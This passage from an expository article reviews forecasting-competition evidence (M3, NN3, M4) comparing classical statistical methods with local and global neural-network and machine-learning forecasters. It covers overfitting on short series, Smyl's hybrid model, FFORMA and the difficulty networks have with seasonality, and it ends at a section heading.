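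The NN3 competition repeated the comparison with 111 of M3's monthly series and attracted 59 submissions. Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos (2011), in *Advances in forecasting with neural networks?*, report that only one network had a lower sMAPE than damped exponential smoothing. That network scored 15.18%, behind Theta at 14.89% but ahead of Autobox, a commercial program for automatic ARIMA modelling, at 15.95%. On MASE, Autobox did better than the network, scoring 1.18 to the network's 1.25, and the network fell to eleventh place. A new and complex statistical method won overall.

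NN3 also had some encouraging results for networks. On short seasonal series, which the organisers considered the hardest, the best method used echo state networks. These are recurrent networks whose internal weights stay at random values, so training only estimates the output weights. Combinations of learning methods also beat combinations of statistical ones. One award-winning entry, described in *MLP ensembles improve long term prediction accuracy over single networks* (2011), trained 15 perceptrons on each series and used the median of their forecasts.

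### Eight learners and no baseline

Ahmed and colleagues compared learning methods to find the best one. They used the 1,045 monthly M3 series with more than 80 values, held out the last 18 months of each, and made only one-step forecasts. That left 63 to 108 months for training. They took logarithms, deseasonalised the series where a test found seasonality, and rescaled the values. They used cross-validation on the training months to choose how many lags, from one to five, to use as inputs.

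Three of the eight learners were the perceptron, nearest neighbours and a single regression tree. The other five were:

- a Bayesian neural network, which is a perceptron with a built-in preference for small weights and therefore for smooth functions
- a radial basis network, which adds up bell-shaped curves, each covering one region of the inputs
- kernel regression, which averages all past targets and gives more weight to those with similar inputs
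- a Gaussian process, which also relies on similar inputs but derives the weights from a probability model
- support vector regression, which ignores small errors and penalises complexity.

The perceptron had the lowest error, with an sMAPE of 8.57%, followed by the Gaussian process at 9.47%. The tree (12.05%) and the radial basis network (12.45%) had the highest errors.

Part of the perceptron's success came from its ability to become a linear model. Cross-validation could choose zero hidden units, which leaves an ordinary linear autoregression. On the series where this happened, the perceptron's error was 8.48%, compared with 9.81% for the Gaussian process. The errors were much closer on the series where the perceptron kept hidden units, at 8.69% for the perceptron and 8.88% for the Gaussian process.

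The study included no classical method, so it could not show whether any of these scores were good. Naive 2, a simple benchmark, later scored 8.58% on the same test months in the 2018 comparison, so the best of the eight learners had only matched it.

That figure also casts doubt on another of the study's results. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the learners on differenced series, errors rose to between 15% and 21%. They suggested that differencing throws away useful information about the level of the series. But a model of the differences that always predicted no change would have scored about as well as Naive 2, so these learners had nearly twice the error of a model that had learned nothing. Severe overfitting or a mistake in converting the forecasts back to levels could explain errors that large, but lost information about the level cannot.

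### The 2018 comparison

Makridakis and colleagues began their study after they failed to replicate a 2017 article on stock-market forecasting. The article's results looked too accurate for series so close to random walks, and the team got no answer to its requests for details. The team then used the same 1,045 series and 18 test months as Ahmed and colleagues, and added eight classical methods and two more machine-learning methods, a simple recurrent network and an LSTM.

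They ran two tests. In the one-step test, each method forecast each of the last 18 months using the actual values before it. In the 18-step test, each method forecast all 18 months from a fixed origin. Of the learners, they included only the two that had done best in the one-step test. The table gives both learners' results from the recursive strategy, which worked best for each.

| Method | One-step sMAPE (%) | One-step MASE | 18-step sMAPE (%) | 18-step MASE |
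|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 7.12 | 0.47 | 11.26 | 0.92 |
| ARIMA | 7.19 | 0.47 | 11.28 | 0.89 |
| Damped smoothing | 7.19 | 0.48 | 11.02 | 0.92 |
| Comb | 7.20 | 0.48 | 10.97 | 0.91 |
| Theta | 7.23 | 0.48 | 10.89 | 0.90 |
| Simple smoothing | 7.25 | 0.49 | 11.26 | 0.97 |
| Holt | 7.32 | 0.48 | 11.51 | 0.94 |
| Bayesian network | 8.17 | 0.53 | 12.09 | 0.93 |
| Perceptron | 8.39 | 0.55 | 12.29 | 0.96 |
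| Naive 2 | 8.58 | 0.56 | 12.77 | 1.05 |
| Support vector regression | 8.88 | 0.61 | – | – |
| Gaussian process | 9.14 | 0.62 | – | – |
| Recurrent network | 9.48 | 0.54 | – | – |
| Kernel regression | 9.49 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Radial basis network | 9.57 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Regression tree | 10.28 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Nearest neighbours | 11.49 | 0.80 | – | – |
| LSTM | 11.67 | 0.72 | – | – |

In the one-step test, every classical method except Naive 2 beat every machine-learning method on both measures. ARIMA's sMAPE was 12% lower than that of the Bayesian network, the best of the machine-learning methods. Eight of the ten machine-learning methods did worse than Naive 2 on sMAPE.

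The 18-step result is closer than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes the learners as "dominated" on both measures and at all horizons, but on MASE the Bayesian network beat both Holt and simple smoothing and trailed ARIMA by 0.93 to 0.89. The recurrent network's ranking in the one-step test also depends on the measure: it was fifth among the ten learners on sMAPE but second on MASE, where it also beat Naive 2.

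The study also tried the other two multi-step strategies. The perceptron's sMAPE was 12.29% with recursive forecasts, 12.77% with 18 separate networks, and 13.49% with one network with 18 outputs. On NN5, by contrast, multi-output strategies did best. A likely reason is the shortage of data. The largest one-output network had 78 weights, and with 18 outputs it would have 282. Each training row also needs 18 future values, so the same history yields fewer rows.

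### Did the design favour either side?

Several choices put the machine-learning models at a disadvantage. They could use at most five lags as inputs, so none of them had the value from a year earlier. Deseasonalising the data first made up for much of this, but not for slower patterns. The recurrent network and the LSTM each had only three inputs and six hidden units. Because tuning was slow, the team chose this architecture on a random sample of series and used it for every series. Even an LSTM this small has at least about 200 weights.

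The perceptron could no longer turn into a linear model either, because the 2018 study always gave it at least three hidden units (twice the number of inputs plus one). Training ran for up to 500 passes, with no check on held-out data to stop it earlier. ARIMA software, by contrast, uses the AIC to limit the number of parameters.

Other choices helped the learners. Makridakis and colleagues chose the preprocessing by comparing the perceptron's errors on the test months, which gave it an advantage no real forecaster has. They then applied the same steps to the other nine learners, which may have suited some of them badly. They also chose the two learners for the 18-step test by their scores on those months, which again favours the learners. These choices don't change the one-step result. Even with the preprocessing that gave it its lowest sMAPE, the perceptron scored 7.96%, behind Holt's 7.32%.

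The team also tried averaging 100 perceptrons per series and found the gain negligible. This seems to conflict with the success of combined networks in NN3. The two studies used different networks and different series, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

A later run by much the same team makes the 18-step result look less secure. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, report an 18-step sMAPE of 11.98% for ARIMA on the same 1,045 series, up from 11.28%. ETS was almost unchanged at 11.17%. The Bayesian network's 12.09%, carried over from 2018, is then only 0.11 points behind ARIMA:

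| Months ahead | ARIMA sMAPE, 2022 run (%) | Bayesian network sMAPE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 9.55 | 9.39 |
| 7 to 12 | 11.03 | 12.08 |
| 13 to 18 | 15.36 | 14.80 |

A change in software or preprocessing could explain why ARIMA did worse. Either way, ARIMA's lead over the best local network at 18 steps is about as large as the effect of details in how one runs ARIMA. The classical methods as a group were still ahead, since ETS beat the Bayesian network in all three ranges and the median of the ARIMA and ETS forecasts scored 10.97%. In the same paper, only an ensemble of deep networks trained on many series together beat that median forecast, scoring 10.41%.

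### Why short series lead to overfitting

A model overfits when it treats noise in the training data as a pattern. In the 2018 one-step test, the perceptron fitted the training months better than ARIMA, with a scaled squared error of 2.11% against 2.59%, but forecast worse. The radial basis network, the regression tree and kernel regression had the closest fits and were among the worst forecasters. The LSTM fitted better than the simpler recurrent network but forecast worse. Overfitting does not explain the failure of nearest neighbours, which had one of the poorest fits as well as one of the largest forecast errors.

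A standard result for linear regression shows how overfitting depends on the amount of data. Suppose that a model has $k$ coefficients, $n$ training rows and noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and that it can represent the true pattern exactly. Its expected squared errors are

$$\text{training: } \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right) \qquad \text{new data: } \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

where "new data" means fresh noise at the same inputs. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a five-lag autoregression ($k = 6$) and a model with as many coefficients as the perceptron has weights ($k = 78$) compare as follows:

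| Rows | Coefficients | Training error | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 78 | 0.22 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 78 | 0.92 | 1.08 |

At 100 rows, the larger model fits the training data far better but does far worse on new data. At 1,000 rows, the difference is small. A real perceptron overfits less than this because its weights start small and training stops before it fits the training data as closely as it could.

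The larger model can still win if the true pattern is curved. Suppose that the small model misses some curvature, which adds a fixed amount $B$ to its squared error, and that the large model captures it. The two have equal errors when

$$B + \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{6}{n}\right) = \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{78}{n}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{72\,\sigma^2}{B}$$

If the missing curvature adds error equal to a tenth of the noise variance, the large model overtakes the linear one at 720 rows, or 60 years of monthly data. The large model never overtakes if the series is truly linear, because $B$ is then zero.

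Makridakis and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusions that M3's business series are short, and that flexible methods might have a significant advantage on longer series or on data with non-linear patterns.

### What happened with longer series

Cerqueira and colleagues tested the sample-size explanation. They collected 90 series from fields such as health care, physics and economics, each with at least 1,000 values, and cut each to 1,000. They ran a rolling-origin test that started with 18 training values and added one at a time until the series ended. At each step they ranked ten methods by MASE and averaged the ranks over the 90 series. This produced a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data. Each series appears at every length, so differences between long and short series cannot explain the trend.

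The five classical methods were ARIMA, ETS, Theta, seasonal naive and TBATS, an extension of exponential smoothing. The five learners, none of them a neural network, were a random forest, a Gaussian process, a penalised linear regression, a method that joins straight-line segments (MARS) and a rule-based model. Each took ten lags as inputs. The rule-based model sorts rows into groups as a tree does, then applies a linear regression within each group.

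For one-step forecasts, the classical methods did better when the training set was small, including at 144 values, which Cerqueira and colleagues give as the length of the longest series in the 2018 study. The learners overtook them as the training set grew, even after the team removed seasonal naive, whose poor scores had made the classical group look worse. The first part of the curve is weak evidence, since a series of 18 values with ten lags gives the learners only eight rows.

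The machine-learning models' lead over ARIMA was small. Averaged over all training sizes, the rule-based model had the best rank at 5.11 and ARIMA was second at 5.26, where the average rank among ten methods is 5.5. ARIMA came this close even though almost 90% of the training sets had more than 144 values, a size at which the machine-learning models should have had the advantage. Ranks also don't measure how much more accurate one method was than another.

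At 18 steps the learners caught up but did not overtake:

| Method | Group | Average rank, 18 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | Classical | 4.77 |
| Rule-based model | Learner | 4.95 |
| Penalised linear regression | Learner | 4.97 |
| TBATS | Classical | 5.11 |
| Gaussian process | Learner | 5.24 |
| ETS | Classical | 5.43 |
| MARS | Learner | 5.69 |
| Random forest | Learner | 5.74 |
| Theta | Classical | 6.12 |
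| Seasonal naive | Classical | 6.98 |

Excluding seasonal naive, the classical methods and the learners average nearly the same, at 5.36 and 5.32. The two best learners are both built on linear regression, so highly flexible functions explain little of their success.

Cerqueira and colleagues suggest two reasons why more data helped less when forecasting 18 steps ahead. Longer forecasts are more uncertain, so the learners may need more than 1,000 values. The learners also forecast recursively, and another strategy might have worked better.

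An experiment in the 2022 paper supports the second reason. Makridakis and colleagues fitted Holt's method to the 1,045 M3 series twice, once to minimise the one-step error and once to minimise the average error over 18 steps. The one-step version was better at short horizons and worse at long ones. A recursive learner is also trained to minimise the one-step error, and more data does not remove the mismatch between that training and long-horizon forecasting. ARIMA has the same problem, so the mismatch cannot fully explain why the learners did not overtake it.

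### Short series where the learners kept up

Machine learning methods can sometimes forecast nearly as well as classical ones on short series. *Comparison of stochastic and machine learning methods for multi-step ahead forecasting* (Papacharalampous, Tyralis and Koutsoyiannis, 2019) compared 11 classical methods with nine versions of neural networks, random forests and support vector machines. The tests used 48,000 series simulated from 12 linear processes, half with 100 values and half with 300, and 405 real series of annual river flow with 100 values each. The researchers concluded that the two groups "may produce equally useful forecasts".

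This is a surprisingly good result for the learners, because linear data should suit ARIMA, and some of the ARIMA models for the simulated series had the correct number of lags and past errors. The learners had some protection from overfitting, since the networks could drop their hidden layer, as in the 2010 study. The simulated series also had no trend or seasonality, and annual river flows have no seasonal cycle, so the test left out two of the main difficulties in M3. The hydrologists also used a looser standard for a tie, since they consider small differences in accuracy unimportant in their field, while the M competitions rank methods by such differences.

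Averages over a whole collection may also hide the series on which learners do well. Riba, Malan and Mudimu (2023), in *Machine learning methods do have a place in univariate time series forecasting*, object to judging methods by such averages, for instance over the 100,000 series of M4. But to benefit from those cases, a forecaster must identify them in advance. Ahmed and colleagues found evidence that past errors can help. A learner with a smaller error than another in one month tended to have a smaller error the next month too, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.63 depending on the pair. They measured this only between learners, so it is unclear how well past errors would help in choosing between a learner and ARIMA.

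## What changed when one model was trained on many series?

Training on many series together gives far more data to a flexible model that would badly overfit one short series. The drawback is that every series must then use the same function. The two best entries in the 2018 M4 competition both learned from large, mixed collections of series. Their success cast doubt on forecasters' long-held assumption that this approach would work only for groups of similar series, such as the sales of related products.

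### Why one function can serve very different series

*Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, by Pablo Montero-Manso and Rob Hyndman, gives a short proof that a global model can match any set of local ones. A local method produces a forecast for each series in a collection, and a single function can reproduce all of these forecasts by matching each history to its forecast, like a lookup table. This would fail only if two series had identical histories but different forecasts, which can't happen because a local method always makes the same forecast from the same data. The proof shows that a suitable function exists, but not that training will find one that forecasts well.

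It also assumes that the function takes each series' entire history as input. Suppose two shops both sold 113, 118 and 130 in the last three months, but only one has a slump every January. Local models can learn this difference from each shop's past. A global model with three lags must give both shops the same January forecast, because its inputs are the same for both. With 12 lags, the inputs include last January's sales, so the forecasts can differ. Global models therefore tend to need longer input windows than local ones.

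Montero-Manso and Hyndman also compare the risk of overfitting. Suppose that there are $K$ series, each with $N$ effectively independent observations, and that errors lie between 0 and 1. With high probability, the error on new data exceeds the training error by no more than about

$$\text{local: } \sqrt{\frac{K\log|\mathcal H|}{2NK}} = \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal H|}{2N}} \qquad\qquad \text{global: } \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal J|}{2NK}}$$

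Here $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of functions available to the local method for each series, and $|\mathcal J|$ is the number available to the global method, which chooses once for all series. Both formulas omit a small term for the confidence level. Adding series adds data, but a local method must also choose a function for each new series, so $K$ cancels out. A global method still makes only one choice.

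For example, take 100 observations per series, a local model with 5 coefficients and a global model with 50, and store each coefficient as a 64-bit number:

| Number of series | Limit on the gap, local | Limit on the gap, global |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 0.11 |

At 10 series the limits are equal, because ten local models have 50 coefficients in total, the same as the global model. At 1,000 series, the global model would need 5,000 coefficients for its limit to be as high as the local one. A global model can therefore be much more complex than any single local model without having a higher limit.

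These limits describe the worst case, and a lower limit does not guarantee a lower error. A limit above 1 provides no information, since errors can't exceed 1. The argument also assumes that the series are independent. A thousand sales series that all fell in the same recession contain less information than a thousand independent ones.

### Does the theory hold on real data?

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested the argument with deliberately simple models. A single linear autoregression with 25 lags, fitted to all 617 monthly series from the first M competition, forecast better than automatic ARIMA, ETS and the other local methods. It had 25 coefficients in total, while the ARIMA models had about 1,600. Increasing the number of lags from 12 to 13 improved accuracy by almost 30%.

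The local methods fitted the training data better than the global ones but lost more accuracy on new data. This suggests that the global models had an advantage because they overfitted less, not because they could find complicated patterns that ARIMA misses.

Another experiment tested whether pooling works because the series are alike. The researchers split M4's monthly series at random into ten groups and fitted a separate linear model to each group. The series in a random group are no more alike than those in the full collection, and each model had only a tenth of the data. The ten models still forecast better than a single linear model fitted to all the series, because the single model was too simple for so much data.

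Models trained on pooled series are not always more accurate than ARIMA. When the researchers pooled all 100,000 M4 series, from yearly to hourly, and used only 12 lags, the global models were less accurate than ARIMA at one step ahead. ARIMA's MASE was 0.762, against 0.928 for the global linear model and 0.815 for a global network. Adding inputs that described each series, including its frequency, lowered the network's MASE to 0.760, about the same as ARIMA's.

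### What happened in M4

The M4 organisers ranked methods by an overall weighted average (OWA). They divided each method's sMAPE and MASE by those of Naive 2 and averaged the two ratios, so a method with a score below 1 beat Naive 2. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, 50 of the 248 participants submitted forecasts for all 100,000 series.

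The six pure machine-learning entries did badly. *The M4 Competition* (2018), the organisers' first report, shows that none beat Comb, the average of three smoothing methods, and only one beat Naive 2. Simple averages of classical methods did much better. Makridakis and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that a median of four such methods came sixth, not far behind the second-placed entry.

Machine learning did better on hourly data. In a later replication, *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) found that simple machine-learning models beat the statistical methods on M4's hourly series and came close to the competition's winner. Those series have at least 700 values each, so the result fits the explanation that machine learning failed on short monthly series because they had too few values.

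Slawek Smyl, a forecaster at Uber, won the M4 competition. Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018), in *M4 Forecasting Competition*, write that networks trained across many series tend to "average their responses too much", so their forecasts are not specific enough to each series. Smyl's solution was to make part of the model local to each series.

### Smyl's hybrid, step by step

Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes a model that combines exponential smoothing for each series with a shared LSTM network. The smoothing part tracks the level $l_t$ and the seasonal factors $s_t$. For monthly data:

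$$l_t = \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\,l_{t-1} \qquad\qquad s_{t+12} = \beta\,\frac{y_t}{l_t} + (1-\beta)\,s_t$$

Every series has its own $\alpha$, $\beta$ and starting seasonal factors. The equations have no slope term because the network forecasts the trend, which need not be a straight line.

Suppose that for the invented shop, $\alpha$ is 0.3, November's level was 111 and December's seasonal factor is 1.15. December's sales of 130 give a new level of 0.3 × 130 / 1.15 + 0.7 × 111 = 111.6. The model then divides each value in the input window by this level and by the value's own seasonal factor, and takes the logarithm. December becomes log(130 / (111.6 × 1.15)) = 0.013. A small shop and a national economy then produce inputs of similar size, so one network can learn from both.

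The LSTM reads the window and outputs numbers for all 18 future months at once. To get the forecast for $h$ months ahead, the model reverses the preparation:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \exp(\text{output}_h) \times l_t \times s_{t+h}$$

If the output for January is 0.008 and January's factor is 0.95, the forecast is 1.008 × 111.6 × 0.95, or about 107.

Smyl's program fits the seasonal adjustment and the neural network together, whereas an analyst would normally deseasonalise the data before training the network. When a forecast misses, the training routine adjusts both the network's shared weights and that series' own smoothing coefficients. The seasonal factors are therefore fitted to improve the forecasts, while in an ordinary decomposition they are fitted only to describe the past well.

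Smyl also added a penalty for levels that moved unevenly, because the network otherwise overfitted leftover seasonal patterns. He thinks the entry might not have won without the penalty. The network's LSTM layers were dilated, meaning that some took their previous state from several steps back instead of one. In Smyl's tests, ordinary LSTM layers did slightly worse, and networks without recurrence did worse still.

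Smyl also trained the model several times from different random starting weights, and averaged the forecasts from the last few passes of every run to produce the submitted forecasts. For yearly, weekly, daily and hourly data, he trained several networks at the same time, each on the series it forecast best.

The hybrid had an sMAPE close to 10% below that of Comb and was the best of all 61 methods on the 48,000 monthly series, according to *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM end Exponential Smoothing Model* (2020). It did less well on daily and weekly data. Smyl had concentrated on the yearly, quarterly and monthly series, which made up 95% of the collection, but later work showed that the smoothing coefficients were also changing too slowly during training. A higher learning rate for them brought the daily and weekly results up to the level of the best benchmarks.

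M4 does not show how much of the hybrid's lead came from pooling. The hybrid differed from ARIMA in its shared network, its jointly fitted smoothing and its extensive averaging, and the competition tested these features only in combination.

### Learning how to weight classical forecasts

The runner-up, *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2018), used machine learning to set the weight of each of several standard methods for a given series, rather than to forecast values directly.

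*Improving Accuracy Without Losing Interpretability* (2022) sets out the training procedure. For each series, the program holds back the last stretch and computes features of the rest, such as the strength of its trend or seasonality. It fits every classical method to the earlier part and records each one's error on the held-back part. XGBoost then learns a rule that turns the features $f_n$ of series $n$ into weights $w_m$ for the methods, so as to minimise

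$$\sum_n \sum_m w_m(f_n)\,L_{m,n}$$

where $L_{m,n}$ is method $m$'s error on series $n$. If ARIMA's error on a series is 0.8 and Theta's is 1.2, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 contribute 0.92 to the sum. For a new forecast, the program computes the series' features, looks up the weights and averages the classical forecasts accordingly.

Each series is one training example here, so a hundred thousand series give XGBoost plenty to learn from even if each has only a few dozen values. However, the formula adds up the methods' separate errors, so it doesn't account for errors that cancel when one method's forecast is too high and another's is too low.

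The learned weights still helped. *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022) reports that FFORMA's OWA was 14% lower than that of a plain average of the same nine methods. Weighting the methods also beat using the features to pick one method for each series.

The M4 results favoured cross-learning, but both leading entries combined a learned component with classical methods. According to *ModelRadar* (2025), pure machine-learning entries first beat classical methods in M5, in 2020.

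### How DeepAR, WaveNet and N-BEATS make a forecast

Networks without a classical component also improved. Three well-known designs, all normally trained as global models, produce their forecasts in different ways.

DeepAR is a recurrent network. At each step it reads the latest value, rescaled by the typical size of the series, and outputs a probability distribution for the next one. For the shop's January, that might be a mean of 106 with a standard deviation of 4. The program draws a random value from this distribution, say 109, and uses it as the input for February. Repeating this to the end of the horizon gives one possible future. After a hundred or more of these runs, the median for each month can serve as the forecast, and the spread shows the uncertainty.

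WaveNet, originally designed to generate speech, uses convolutions. Each filter in the first layer combines two neighbouring values. Filters in the second layer combine two results that are two steps apart, those in the third combine results four steps apart, and the gap keeps doubling. Four layers cover 16 values and ten cover 1,024, so the network can use a long history with few weights. Each filter uses only present and past values. The forecasting version divides the range of possible values into bins and predicts the probability of each. Like DeepAR, it forecasts recursively.

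N-BEATS is a chain of small perceptrons, called blocks, with no recurrence or convolutions. Each block takes in a whole window and outputs both a forecast for the full horizon and an approximation of the window. The network subtracts the approximation from the block's input and passes the remainder to the next block, which fits what the earlier ones did not capture. The final forecast is the sum of the blocks' forecasts. One version restricts some blocks to smooth curves and others to repeating waves, so a user can see the trend and the seasonality separately.

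### Two hundred networks against two classical models

Makridakis and colleagues tested four neural networks (DeepAR, WaveNet, Feed-Forward and Transformer) on the 1,045 monthly M3 series from their 2018 study. Feed-Forward is a perceptron with several hidden layers that forecasts the whole horizon at once. The Transformer uses attention, which gives each past step its own weight when making a forecast. All four came from Amazon's GluonTS software toolkit, and Amazon also supported the study with a research award.

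The team trained 50 networks of each type and took the median of their forecasts. For the combined result, they took the median of all 200. The main classical opponent was the median of just two forecasts, from ARIMA and ETS. The results on the 18-step test were:

| Method | Models combined | sMAPE (%) | MASE | Computing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 1 | 11.98 | 0.91 | 44 |
| ETS | 1 | 11.17 | 0.90 | 34 |
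| ARIMA and ETS | 2 | 10.97 | 0.88 | 78 |
| DeepAR | 50 | 11.25 | 0.93 | 9,064 |
| Transformer | 50 | 11.36 | 0.96 | 1,374 |
| Feed-Forward | 50 | 11.51 | 0.91 | 1,370 |
| WaveNet | 50 | 11.51 | 0.97 | 8,872 |
| All four networks | 200 | 10.41 | 0.86 | 20,680 |

None of the four network types beat ETS on its own, even with 50 copies of each. Combined, they had an sMAPE 5.1% lower than the classical pair and a MASE 2.3% lower. The combination took about two weeks of computing, plus another 7,289 hours to search for good settings across the four types, while the classical pair took 78 minutes. The team found that about 75 networks would have been nearly as accurate as 200, with roughly a third of the computing.

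The 200 networks were 8.1% less accurate than the classical pair at one month ahead but 8.4% more accurate at 18 months.

### Does the training target explain the pattern?

Makridakis and colleagues attribute this pattern to the error each method is trained to minimise. ARIMA and ETS software minimises the one-step error. The networks, in their account, learn to forecast the whole horizon, so they lose some accuracy at early steps but gain accuracy at later ones. The team also found that Holt's method did better at long horizons when they fitted it to 18-step errors, which shows that the training target can have this effect.

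The results for the separate networks fit the explanation only in part:

| sMAPE (%) | 1 month | 4 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA and ETS | 7.91 | 9.96 | 10.73 | 15.07 |
| Perceptron from 2018 (local) | 7.98 | 9.81 | 13.23 | 17.20 |
| DeepAR | 8.05 | 9.78 | 10.91 | 15.16 |
| Transformer | 8.86 | 9.92 | 11.12 | 15.68 |
| Feed-Forward | 10.35 | 11.30 | 11.91 | 14.08 |
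| WaveNet | 10.06 | 12.11 | 11.20 | 14.50 |
| All four networks | 8.55 | 9.76 | 10.06 | 13.81 |

Feed-Forward's results fit an explanation based on the training target well. It trains on all 18 months together, and it had the highest error of any method here at one month but the lowest of the four networks at 18. DeepAR normally trains on the next value only, as ARIMA does, and its errors stayed close to those of the two classical models at both horizons. WaveNet also forecasts one value at a time, but its results look like Feed-Forward's, so something other than the training target must be involved.

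Combining forecasts probably helped too. At 18 months, the combined forecast beat each of its four component forecasts. Forecasts from different networks differ more as the horizon grows, so a median can cancel more error. At one month, the two weak networks made the combination less accurate than DeepAR. The paper suggests combining classical methods and networks by horizon. A forecaster could avoid the short-term loss by using classical methods for the first few months and networks for the rest.

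### Was it a fair contest?

Comparing 200 networks with two classical models may seem unfair, so the team checked whether the number of network types explained the result. They combined the four types in pairs on all 3,003 M3 series. Every pair beat ARIMA and ETS, by between 0.4% and 6.1%. The best pair, DeepAR with Feed-Forward, had an sMAPE of 12.25%, practically the same as the 12.27% for all four types. The networks therefore did not need all four types to beat the classical models. But each pair still contained 100 networks, so the test does not show how two single networks would have done.

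The choice of classical opponent also affects the size of the gap. These are the sMAPEs over all 3,003 series:

| Method | sMAPE (%) |
|---|---|
| All four networks | 12.27 |
| N-BEATS, best version | 12.37 |
| DeepAR | 12.71 |
| EXP | 12.71 |
| ARIMA and ETS | 13.04 |
| Theta | 13.05 |
| Feed-Forward | 13.37 |
| Transformer | 13.42 |
| ARIMA | 13.94 |
| WaveNet | 13.96 |
| Naive 2 | 15.46 |

EXP, a local statistical method from 2019, smooths the data and uses a variation of Theta. It matched 50 DeepAR networks. The full set of 200 networks beat EXP by only 3.5% and the ARIMA and ETS pair by 5.9%. The M3 outcomes had been public since 2000, so the developers of all the methods newer than M3 could see what had worked, which gave those methods an advantage over the original entries.

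The result held when the team repeated the test from two forecast origins. The 200 networks had an error of 12.60%, compared with 13.50% for the classical pair. The networks' lead was 7.3% on yearly series, 7.5% on quarterly ones and 5.5% on monthly ones. In a regression of each side's errors on features of the series, the networks handled noise better, while the classical pair handled strong seasonality better.

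### Why did pooled linear regression fail?

If pooling alone were enough, a simple global model should also have done well. Makridakis and colleagues included one, a linear regression similar to Montero-Manso and Hyndman's. It scored 16.99% over all 3,003 series, worse than Naive 2:

| sMAPE (%) | Lags | Pooled linear regression | Naive 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 | 16.72 | 17.88 |
| Quarterly | 8 | 17.52 | 9.95 |
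| Monthly | 18 | 17.57 | 16.89 |
| Other | 8 | 4.78 | 6.30 |

The team attributes these results to a linear model being too simple for seasonal series with different patterns. That may explain the monthly result, but the quarterly error seems too large for this explanation. With eight lags, a linear model can reproduce the naive rule by putting all its weight on lag 1, or seasonal naive by putting it all on lag 4, so it is hard to see why the best linear rule would have nearly twice the error of Naive 2.

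The errors by horizon suggest that recursion was part of the problem. Over all the series, the regression was about as accurate as Naive 2 at one step ahead (10.42% error against 10.45%) but much less accurate at eight steps (19.28% against 14.51%). A small bias in the one-step model could grow each time a forecast was fed back in as input. Scaling could also matter, because the series with the largest values dominate a least-squares fit if the data are not scaled first. Montero-Manso and Hyndman divided each series by its average naive error before pooling.

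Their own linear model was also much less accurate than the local methods on M3's monthly data, where the shortest series limited how many lags it could use. A global deep network with the same inputs came close to the local methods. When they kept only the longer series, which allowed more lags, the linear model outperformed the local methods. The 18 lags in the 2022 test may therefore have been too few for a model this simple.

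## Why do neural networks miss seasonality?

A basic neural network forecasts from a short run of past values. Unless the analyst supplies the month or deseasonalises the data first, those values are the network's only evidence of the time of year. That evidence is poor when the input window is shorter than the seasonal cycle, the history covers only a few cycles, or trend and noise obscure the pattern. Between 1992 and 2007, researchers disagreed about whether networks could still learn seasonality. Differences in which lags the networks had as inputs explain much of the disagreement.

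### A window shorter than the cycle

The easiest seasonal pattern is a pure sine wave with a period of 12 months and no noise. Two lags are enough to continue it:

$$y_{t+1} = 2\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{12}\right) y_t - y_{t-1} \approx 1.732\,y_t - y_{t-1}$$

If the wave swings between −10 and 10, the values 5 and 8.66 are followed by 1.732 × 8.66 − 5 = 10, the peak. The next value is 1.732 × 10 − 8.66 = 8.66, as the wave starts back down.

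Few sales patterns are that smooth. Any pattern that repeats every 12 months is the sum of a constant and sine waves with periods of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2 months. Each wave adds two lags to the shortest linear rule that predicts the pattern, except the two-month wave, which adds one, as does the constant. An arbitrary monthly pattern can therefore need all 12 lags, and the rule is then to repeat last year's value, as the seasonal naive method does.

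A neural network can also use non-linear rules, but these don't help if the window lacks the necessary information. Suppose a shop sells 100 units every month except December, when it sells 130. A network with five lags forecasts June from January to May, which are all 100. Its inputs are the same for every month from June to December, so it must make the same forecast for all seven. The forecast with the lowest squared error is their average, (6 × 100 + 130) / 7 = 104.3. This is slightly too high for six months and far too low for December, and more training or more hidden units would not change it. Eleven lags would solve the problem, because eleven months without a peak mean that the next month is December.

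### What noise does to a short rule

Real sales also vary at random, and the two-lag rule magnifies that variation. If each value contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in the two inputs adds $(1.732^2 + 1^2)\,\sigma^2 = 4\sigma^2$ to the squared error. The noise in the value being forecast adds another $\sigma^2$.

A network trained on noisy data would learn smaller weights. If the noise variance is a tenth of the wave's own variance, the best two weights are about 1.13 and −0.43 instead of 1.732 and −1. They pass on less noise but also flatten the wave. For this sine wave, the expected squared errors are:

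| Rule | Squared error, in multiples of $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|
| Exact two-lag rule | 5.0 |
| Best two-lag weights | 3.4 |
| Seasonal naive | 2.0 |
| Best five-lag weights | 1.5 |
| Average of the same month in five past years | 1.2 |

Five lags work well here because each value helps locate the same smooth wave. They would do much worse on a pattern with a sharp peak, such as the December one.

Noise can also make different times of year look alike. In the first invented shop's figures, sales for April to June were 106, 110 and 112, and sales for August to October were 107, 109 and 113. The corresponding values differ by only 1, but the next value was 108 in July and 118 in November. With random variation of a few units, a three-lag network could not tell the two runs apart. Two more lags would separate these particular runs, but the network would still have to learn the difference from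 a few noisy examples.

### Too few cycles

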